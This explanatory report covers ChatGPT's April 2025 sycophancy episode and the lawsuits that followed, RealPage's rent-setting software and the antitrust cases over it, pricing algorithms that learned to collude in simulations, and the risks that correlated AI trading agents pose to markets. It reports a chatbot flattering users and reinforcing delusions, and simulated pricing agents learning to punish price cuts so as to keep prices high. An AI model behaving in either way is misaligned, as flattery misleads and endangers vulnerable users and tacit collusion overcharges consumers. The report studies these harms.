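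Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This fits with Cheng and colleagues' results if people prefer approval to condemnation but don't want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already provide. It fits less easily with OpenAI's A/B test, in which people seemed to like the April version. But users in that test brought their own concerns to ChatGPT, and people may welcome flattery about their own lives more than flattery about an investment problem in a survey.

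Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn how much a chatbot flatters and discount its advice accordingly, so flattery misleads them mainly when it exceeds what they are used to. If so, a sudden, unannounced increase like the one in April 2025 is especially likely to mislead people, because they have had no time to adjust. People who used AI less than weekly benefited less from the advice, which is consistent with this explanation.

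The evidence on political attitudes is also mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of four divisive issues in which standard models had no effect, but models set up to flatter or contradict people sometimes did.

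None of these experiments followed people who talked to a chatbot for months, and none was about people in a mental health crisis. The most serious concerns about sycophancy involve those users.

### Users who show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of severe distress in their conversations with it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, a figure that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

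| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. If the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania was the same in April 2025, about 350,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users showed such signs. A model that agrees too readily is much more dangerous for someone with a delusion than for someone who wants praise for a poem, and the update reached both kinds of user.

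The estimates are very uncertain, because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. If 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the estimate would be 0.07%, and about five in seven flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. The detector would also miss anyone in distress who doesn't mention it to ChatGPT.

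Even exact figures would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In any population of 800 million, some people have psychosis or think about suicide, whether or not they use a chatbot. People who are already unwell may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at any hour. The estimates cover one point in time and have no comparison group, so they can't distinguish distress that ChatGPT caused or worsened from distress that it didn't affect or even relieved.

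*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that Moore and colleagues found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chats of psychologically harmed users. These chats show that the model flattered people while they were getting worse, but similar messages may be common in the chats of people who came to no harm. The April update also cannot explain every case. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, notes that people had reported ChatGPT reinforcing delusions before the update, though its author thought the update had made matters much worse.

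The A/B test could provide better evidence if OpenAI chose at random who received the new version early. OpenAI could then compare later signs of distress in that group with those in a similar group that kept the old version. A small test might still miss a real effect because the outcome is so rare. OpenAI's accounts of the episode include no such comparison.

### Changes at OpenAI and protests from users

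After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the A/B results look good, and to announcing subtle updates. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. These measures address the failure of April 2025, when the only warning was qualitative. They are voluntary, and OpenAI decides whether a model has passed.

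OpenAI's results suggest partial progress. In difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose these conversations because models handle them badly, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Some users did not want a less flattering model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 10% of the user discussions it examined, and serious concern in about 9%. Some people described the chatbot's validation as a form of therapy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored the old model for paying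 subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A widely used model is hard to withdraw safely, as well as hard to release safely, because everyone attached to it loses it on the same day.

### Lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They argue that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, just as it blocks requests for copyrighted material.

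In February 2026, a California court grouped this case with 11 others to be managed by one court in San Francisco. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The cases concern GPT-4o as a product, not only the four days in April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

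A separate federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI describes an accident. Internal documents could help settle which account is right, but a company can be at fault for harm it didn't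 intend. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it, and it released the update after its own testers expressed unease.

The lawsuits over deaths raise the same difficulty as the statistics, because the families have to show that the chatbot made a difference to someone who may already have been unwell. A court can at least read the full conversation and hear from people who knew the person. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its products were safe when they were not, which they may be able to prove without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

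## Zillow's house buying and RealPage's rent recommendations

Pricing software can change what people pay for a home without persuading them of anything. Zillow, an American property website, bought houses based on its own price forecasts and lost money when the forecasts were wrong. It closed the house-buying business soon after its errors became large. RealPage, a software company in Texas, recommended rents to landlords who competed with one another. If a landlord followed a recommendation that was too high, the renter paid the difference. RealPage had less reason than Zillow to notice such errors, because its customers were the landlords who received the rent.

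### Zillow's forecasts and losses

Zillow began buying houses in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. Zillow made owners cash offers based on its estimate of what each house would sell for some months later, then repaired the houses it bought and put them back on the market. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It wrote down the value of its unsold houses by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to take over.

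The error on each house was fairly small. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow planned to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or an average of $400,000 each. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter, or 8% of that average price. This figure is rough because Zillow had bought some of the unsold houses earlier. An estimate within 8% would satisfy most people curious about their home's value, but an error of that size can ruin a company that buys thousands of homes and hopes to make a few per cent on each.

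Zillow ended its home-buying business because it found prices too hard to forecast six months or more ahead and the business needed too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Two weeks earlier, Zillow had paused its purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations.

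Zillow's forecasts didn't have to be too high on average for it to overpay, because homeowners chose which offers to accept. Suppose that Zillow makes offers on 300 houses, each worth $400,000. A third of the offers are $20,000 too low, a third are exactly right and a third are $20,000 too high, so the average error is zero. Owners have a good idea of what their homes are worth, and they accept 10 of the low offers, 30 of the accurate ones and 60 of the high ones. Zillow then owns 100 houses and has overpaid by $10,000 on average:

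(60 × $20,000 − 10 × $20,000) ÷ 100 = $10,000

Economists call this adverse selection. An owner may know about a damp basement or a noisy neighbour that doesn't appear in Zillow's data, and Zillow's offer is most likely to look generous on houses like these. Testing the forecasts on all houses would not reveal the problem, because the errors average zero across all 300 offers.

Selection was probably only part of the cause. It was there from the start, so it doesn't explain why the losses became so large in 2021. House prices had risen very fast during the pandemic, which made it hard to predict when they would slow, and Zillow was buying three times as many houses as it sold. The company's published figures don't separate these causes.

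Zillow could at least find out about its mistakes, because every resale gave it a price to compare with its forecast. Its shareholders saw the combined results each quarter. Its shares fell sharply and it cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs, while the sellers who had accepted high offers gained from the errors.

### How RealPage's software recommended a rent

Most public knowledge of RealPage's software comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a complaint by the US government and ten states that the Federal Register printed. The complaint quotes many of the company's documents, but it presents only one side, and no trial has tested its claims. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for commercial rent-setting software. Its main products were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which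 together covered about 3 million flats.

Every night, landlords who used these products gave RealPage data on each lease, including the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and whether the tenant had renewed. They also shared how many people had visited a building or applied to live there. RealPage collected similar data through its other products, for more than 16 million flats in all, and made over 50,000 calls a month to landlords to ask about rents and occupancy. Listings show the asking rent for an empty flat, but not the rent that other tenants agreed to pay when they renewed.

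According to the complaint, AIRM used the pooled data at three stages. The first was training, in which a machine learning model learned from millions of past leases how supply and demand behave. RealPage repeated this training three or four times a year.

Every night, the software then recommended a rent for each floor plan (a group of similar flats in a building, such as its one-bedroom flats). It picked comparable buildings nearby and found their lowest and highest rents. It also forecast how many flats would become empty and how many people would apply, and recommended changing the rent if leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast. If competitors' rents had gone up, it could recommend an increase even when leasing exactly matched the forecast. It calculated the size of a change by estimating how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each possible rent.

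Finally, the software calculated a price for each flat by adjusting the floor plan's rent for things like the view, how long the flat had been empty and when the lease would end. The price was higher for leases that would end when many other flats were due to become available, because a glut of empty flats pushes rents down.

Some of these rules favoured increases. The software would not recommend a rent below the lowest in the comparison group, but it could exceed the highest, which was only a "soft ceiling". The adjustment for a lease's end date could raise a rent but never lower it. Forecasts can be too high or too low, but rules like these pass on more of the errors that raise rents than of those that lower them.

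### How often landlords followed the recommendations

A property manager could reject a recommendation, but accepting was easier. According to the complaint, managers doing their morning review could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one, with a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser read the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Landlords could also set the software to accept recommendations automatically, with default limits on rent changes of 3% a day and 8% a week. One customer complained that RealPage had "made it hard to do anything but" accept.

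RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

None of these figures measures uptake very well. The 40% to 50% may be too low, because a landlord who cuts a recommended increase from $60 to $30 has rejected the recommendation but still been influenced by it. The software also used competitors' data to price individual flats after a landlord had rejected the recommendation for the floor plan. The 85% is probably too high, because many landlords would have come within 5% of the recommendation ($100 on a rent of $2,000) without any advice, by starting from last month's rent. A better measure would compare the final rent with what the same landlord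 would have charged without the software, but nobody can observe that directly.

A recommendation can raise rents even if it is not the best price for the landlord who receives it. A busy manager may accept a slightly high figure rather than write a justification for rejecting it. The best price also depends on what other landlords charge, so an increase that would lose money for one landlord acting alone can be profitable if others raise their rents too. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats at $2,000 a month. If only this landlord raises the rent to $2,060, five tenants leave for cheaper buildings nearby, and monthly income falls from $200,000 to $195,700. If the nearby buildings raise their rents too, only one tenant leaves, and income rises to $203,940.

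RealPage's staff seem to have understood this. The complaint quotes a vice president saying that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from doing that by agreement. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on a later settlement argues that landlords who can't see one another's confidential data are more likely to compete on price, because each has to worry about losing a tenant to a cheaper building.

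### Performative prediction and a toy model

RealPage's recommendations also affected the data behind its later recommendations. If landlords follow a high recommendation, next month's leases show higher rents, and the software treats these as evidence of what renters will pay. This is an example of performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which people act on a model's predictions, their actions change the data, and developers retrain the model on the changed data.

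Economists and sociologists studied such effects long before machine learning. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives the example of the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which became more accurate because traders used it. Zillow's published estimates may work similarly, since *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that the estimates directly affect sale prices.

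Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in 2020. They defined a prediction rule as performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data after people have acted on it, so retraining doesn't change it. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions.

A toy model shows how a small bias can grow through this kind of feedback. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what RealPage did. Suppose that a share s of landlords charge last month's average rent, m, plus a fixed bias, b. The rest ignore the software and charge c. The average rent this month is then:

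new average = s(m + b) + (1 − s)c

Rents stop changing when the new average equals the old one, which happens when:

m = c + sb/(1 − s)

With a bias of $20 a month, the results are as follows.

| Share of landlords who follow the software | Final rise in the average rent | Final rise in followers' rents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 | $40 |
| 0.8 | $80 | $100 |
| 0.9 | $180 | $200 |

The rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is much larger than the rise from 0.5 to 0.8 because only the landlords who ignore the software hold the average down. If everyone followed it, rents would go up by $20 every month without end. At a share of 0.9, the average rises by $18 in the first month and by about $129 in the first year.

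The error would also be hard to notice. Someone who compared the recommendations with the average rent would never find them more than $20 too high, even once the followers were charging $200 more than the other landlords, because the recommendations also raise the average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions affect them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a pricing system is harmless.

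In the toy model, rents stay at c if the software has no bias, however many landlords follow it, and they fall if the bias is −$20. Feedback also has little effect when few landlords take part. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. If all of those landlords followed recommendations with a $20 bias, the average rent would rise by only $10, or by $4 if half of them did. The share could be much higher in some neighbourhoods, though.

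Real rents also depend on things the model leaves out. The increase would be limited because tenants move out or share flats when rents rise, developers build more, and RealPage's software recommends lower rents when flats are empty. But landlords who ignore the software may raise their rents when the building next door becomes more expensive, which would make the increase larger.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

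The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim made the best-known estimate of how pricing software affects rents. They worked out which property managers had adopted the software and when, and combined this with data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in the same market when the economy was strong, and cut them more when it was weak. A landlord would want this from a good forecast, and on its own it doesn't suggest collusion.

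Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether the landlords were competing. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, and calculated what rents would be if each landlord maximised its own profit and what they would be if landlords using the same software maximised their joint profit. The actual rents fitted joint pricing better. The researchers estimated the extra cost at about $25 a month for each flat priced with the software.

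In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a similar approach for 2023 and got a larger figure. It estimated that the software cost renters in buildings that used it an average of $70 a month, and $181 a month in Atlanta. It put the total for the year at $3.8 billion and thought the true cost was probably higher.

These estimates are much weaker evidence than a count of overcharged tenants would be, because both depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition. An error of a few per cent in that model would be as large as the effect. The White House calculation also measured the gap between competitive and coordinated rents, so it shows what coordination would cost if it happened, not whether it happened. Its total implies about 4.5 million flats ($3.8 billion ÷ $840 a year), well above the 3 million that the complaint gives for AIRM and YieldStar.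 The difference may come from RealPage's third product, Lease Rent Options, which relies mainly on information that landlords enter themselves and so gives them less opportunity to coordinate through pooled data.

The Real Deal (2025) reports RealPage's claim that its data have historically pushed rents down. The company describes its software as a way for landlords to make informed, independent decisions. Calder-Wang and Kim's results partly support the company's account, because landlords with the software cut rents more in downturns. But a landlord can respond quickly to falling demand and still charge more, on average over several years, than it would under competition. The software probably raised rents somewhat where many landlords used it, but the amount is very uncertain.

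### Simulations and German petrol stations

Pricing algorithms might also raise prices without sharing any confidential data. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published simulations in which two sellers each used a simple learning program to set prices. The programs started with no information about the market, tried different prices and adjusted them based on the resulting profits. Each program had access to the other's past prices, but they had no other contact, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

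The programs nevertheless learned to charge more than competitors normally would. Their profits typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable. Both then gradually returned to high prices. Human cartels use the same kind of punishment to deter members from undercutting each other.

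The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take a shop that changes its prices daily more than a thousand years. The simulated market was also very stable, with the same few sellers throughout. Slow learning has since become less of a limitation. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that LLM-based pricing agents reached high prices in simulated markets within a few hundred rounds. Other researchers have found collusion between simulated trading algorithms.

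Assad, Clark and colleagues studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices much more often. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the study used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters to address this.

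A 2020 working paper found that adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. Better demand forecasting alone wouldn't easily explain this, because stations with no competitors should have gained from it too. Margins took about a year to rise after both stations adopted the software, which would fit algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other.

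The study is still indirect evidence, because the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not see how it worked or whether competing stations used the same supplier. It gives good reason to think that pricing algorithms can weaken competition between a few close rivals, but little indication of how large the effect would be in a city with dozens of landlords.

### The federal case and settlement

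The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. It accused them of breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by sharing confidential data and agreeing to align their pricing. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement on 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the federal government no fine.

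The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which apply for seven years, although the government can end them after four:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally can't use confidential data from competing landlords.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.
- Its existing models can't distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new ones can't distinguish between areas within the country at all.
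- If recommendations can go above the top of the market range by some percentage, they must be able to go below the bottom by the same percentage, and the landlord must choose that percentage.
- RealPage can't pay or require landlords to accept recommendations, and landlords must set their own limits for automatic acceptance.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

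There are exceptions. For example, RealPage can use another owner's data for a new building that lacks two years of its own data, if the landlord has no comparable building and the data come from a different metropolitan area.

Critics objected that the settlement lets RealPage keep using public data to recommend rents to competing landlords. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called it a "sham" and argued that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing (Common Dreams). The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). One of RealPage's lawyers said the settlement would "bless" the legality of the company's products.

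The toy model gives some support to both sides. Its average rent could be calculated entirely from public listings, so a ban on confidential data wouldn't stop the feedback. But the feedback raises rents only if the recommendations are biased upwards, and the rule on equal limits removes one likely source of bias. If the main problem was that landlords could see competitors' actual rents and compete less, the limits on data matter more. The monitor can check RealPage's compliance, but the settlement doesn't require anyone to measure whether rents fall.

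The landlords have made separate deals. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2026) bars Greystar, the country's largest landlord, from sharing confidential data with competitors or using software that relies on their confidential data. It exempts software that meets the terms of RealPage's settlement, so Greystar can go back to RealPage. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats, agreed to similar limits in July 2026.

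### Lawsuits by renters and states

Renters sued before the government did, filing a series of class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest owners and managers of flats (Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). In October 2025, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar (Rico, 2025). More companies settled later, and on 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000 in total (Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*).

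That sum is less than a tenth of what the White House estimated renters had lost in 2023 alone. At Calder-Wang and Kim's figure of $25 a month, renters in 3 million flats would lose about $900 million a year, and the settlements would cover about five months of that. The comparison can't show that the companies paid too little, because they settled without a ruling on whether they had done anything wrong. They deny wrongdoing, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas renters* (2026).

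Several states are still pursuing their own cases. Fortune (2025) reported that the ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit were not part of the federal settlement with RealPage. RealPage argues that this settlement leaves them nothing to sue over, but the states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some landlords, including Greystar and Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor, have settled with groups of nine states. Greystar and LivCor agreed to pay $7 million each.

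A judge ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and four states can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents already covered by the renters' class settlements (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Four years after the first lawsuits, no jury has decided whether the software broke the law. The District's case was due to reach a jury in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

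### The California and New York laws

California and New York passed laws on pricing software in October 2025, and both go further than the federal settlement because they also cover public data. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for price-fixing lawsuits to get past the first stage.

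New York's law covers only housing. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends what to charge, and it also applies to the companies that supply the software. Its start date was 15 December 2025. RealPage sued to block it that November, arguing that recommendations based on public data are free speech. A growing number of cities, including Philadelphia and Seattle, have also banned the practice.

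Laws like these avoid the need to prove that landlords who never spoke to each other had an agreement, a recurring difficulty in the court cases. Under New York's law, a landlord can break the rules by using the software, even if no one shows that it raised a particular tenant's rent. But the law may also prevent uses that would have lowered rents, such as the faster cuts in downturns that Calder-Wang and Kim found.

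## AI trading agents and financial stability

An AI trading agent is a program that takes in information about a market, decides what to buy or sell, and can place the orders itself. It may make hundreds of trades before anyone looks at them, whereas a landlord using RealPage's software could reject the rent it recommended.

Traders have used automated programs for decades, but most follow rules that a person wrote, such as "sell if the price falls 2% in a day". An AI agent receives a goal, such as the highest return for a given level of risk, and works out how to pursue it. Some agents use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned money. Others run on LLMs and can draw conclusions from a news report or a company's accounts.

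A firm can read a fixed trading rule to see when it will trigger a sale, but it has to test an AI agent to find out what the agent will do. Those tests may not include the conditions of the next crisis. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned about "deep trading agents", which Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* describes as semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand.

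### The flash crash of May 2010

Even simple trading programs can cause a crash when they react to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In their official account, published that September, two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the crash to one very large order placed when investors were already nervous.

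At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

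The futures exchange's safety system then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise. By then, many firms' programs had shut off automatically because prices were moving so much, leaving few buyers for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from what they had been moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

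The official account may give the fund's order too much weight. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But as far as anyone has shown, the fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs worked as designed.

Regulators responded to the 2010 crash with new circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large price move. The first paused trading in a single share if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It was later replaced by price bands that move with the market. Since 2013, trading in all US shares has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in one day. The earlier threshold was 10%, which the 2010 crash never reached.

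### Algorithmic monoculture and correlated errors

The programs in the flash crash followed different rules that interacted badly. AI agents could also cause a crash by making the same mistake at the same time. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm.

In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two employers who take turns hiring from the same applicants. If both use the same algorithm, the second employer gets the next name on the same list, with the same errors. If they judge separately, the second employer may spot a good applicant whom the first undervalued. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either employer's own judgment. Each employer may still do better by using it, in which case neither has a reason to stop.

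In a market, correlation between traders' errors limits how much those errors cancel out. Suppose that n traders each estimate the value of a share. Each estimate has an error with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

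variance of the average error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so if ρ is positive, adding traders can never reduce the variance below ρσ². The table shows the typical size (standard deviation) of the average error when each trader's own error is typically $10.

| Correlation between errors | 1 trader | 10 traders | 1,000 traders |
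|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $3.16 | $0.32 |
| 0.3 | $10.00 | $6.08 | $5.48 |
| 0.8 | $10.00 | $9.06 | $8.95 |

If traders' errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a thousand traders cancel out no more error than about three independent ones (1 ÷ 0.3). *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for LLM agents in a market where they trade repeatedly, so their errors can build up. It also finds that more capable agents do not always make the market more stable.

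The formula assumes a constant correlation, but the correlation may be higher in a crisis. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that AI traders that encode market conditions in similar ways can share blind spots that stay hidden until the market is under stress. Their forecasts may differ on most days but agree on the worst ones, so the average correlation over all days would understate the danger.

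AI trading agents can act alike without communicating. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms may settle on similar strategies because they have similar training data and underlying models. Humans can also act alike unintentionally, although the paper says that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional. In August 2007, several investment funds that picked shares with mathematical models made heavy losses together because they held similar shares and sold them at the same time, although none of them had planned it.

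### A simulation of AI investment advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage ordinary people's savings to estimate how much correlated agents could deepen a market fall. The simulation is not evidence that such a crisis has happened, and there is still almost no data on real trades by these agents.

Each simulated client has an agent that trades 20 stocks and holds cash. The agent assesses each stock and updates its investment plan when the client talks to it. Clients do this more often after a big market move. An automatic risk check runs every day, and the agent carries out any trades at once. Half of the agents have a volatility target, a rule that cuts their stock holdings when prices swing more. Three in ten have a drawdown control, which halves their stock holdings after a client's savings fall more than 15% from their peak.

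The agents' combined orders then move prices. The price change grows with the square root of the amount traded, so four times as much selling pushes a price down twice as far. The next day's risk checks use the new prices.

Kohli based the simulated market on 8,312 days of real returns from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli took the AI suppliers' market shares from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one supplier had 80.5%, and the similarity between different models' views from earlier research on LLMs. The simulations usually assumed that agents manage 5% of the market.

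#### The monoculture floor

The simulation applies the same logic as the variance formula to agents that use several AI suppliers. The average correlation between two agents' views is:

(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's circumstances, and c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all AI models. H is the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same supplier. Kohli set h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, which gives a correlation of about 0.49. Millions of agents would then have views only as varied as those of about two independent investors (1 ÷ 0.49). Even if the agents were spread evenly over an unlimited number of suppliers, the equivalent number of investors would rise only to 3.5, because different models would still have a lot in common. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor.

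#### The multiplier for simultaneous selling

Selling can also feed on itself. Suppose that a fall in prices makes agents sell, and that this pushes prices down by a further fraction k of the first fall. That leads to another fall of k², and so on. The total is:

first fall × (1 + k + k² + ...) = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

A 2% fall becomes 4% if k is 0.5 and 10% if k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the fall never ends by itself. The value of k rises with the share of the market that agents manage, the proportion of agents with selling rules, and the effect of each sale on the price.

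This feedback was weak in the full simulation. Its estimated strength reached only 0.06 in an extreme version where every agent had selling rules and prices fell in direct proportion to sales. By the formula, that would make a price fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from many agents selling at once rather than from later rounds of selling.

#### Effects on the simulated market

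Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, the agents' own trading pushed the share index down over five days by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which used the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days. The ratio is imprecise, with a margin of error of plus or minus 0.79 at a 5% share.

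The risk would be easy to miss because the agents hardly changed the index's ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

Concentration among AI suppliers did not make the market-wide falls worse. If every agent prefers banks to oil companies, they all sell oil shares and buy bank shares, which can move the prices of individual shares sharply but involves little selling of the market as a whole. The automatic risk rules caused the market-wide selling, because they made many agents reduce all their shareholdings on the same day. Such rules are much older than LLMs. Before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60 to $90 billion of shares with portfolio insurance, which meant using formulas to sell as prices fell.

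Kohli also added agents to real market histories. In the 2020 crash, these shares fell 39.7%, and agents with 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crash of 2008, the agents made the low about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before prices reached the bottom.

#### Shared misinformation

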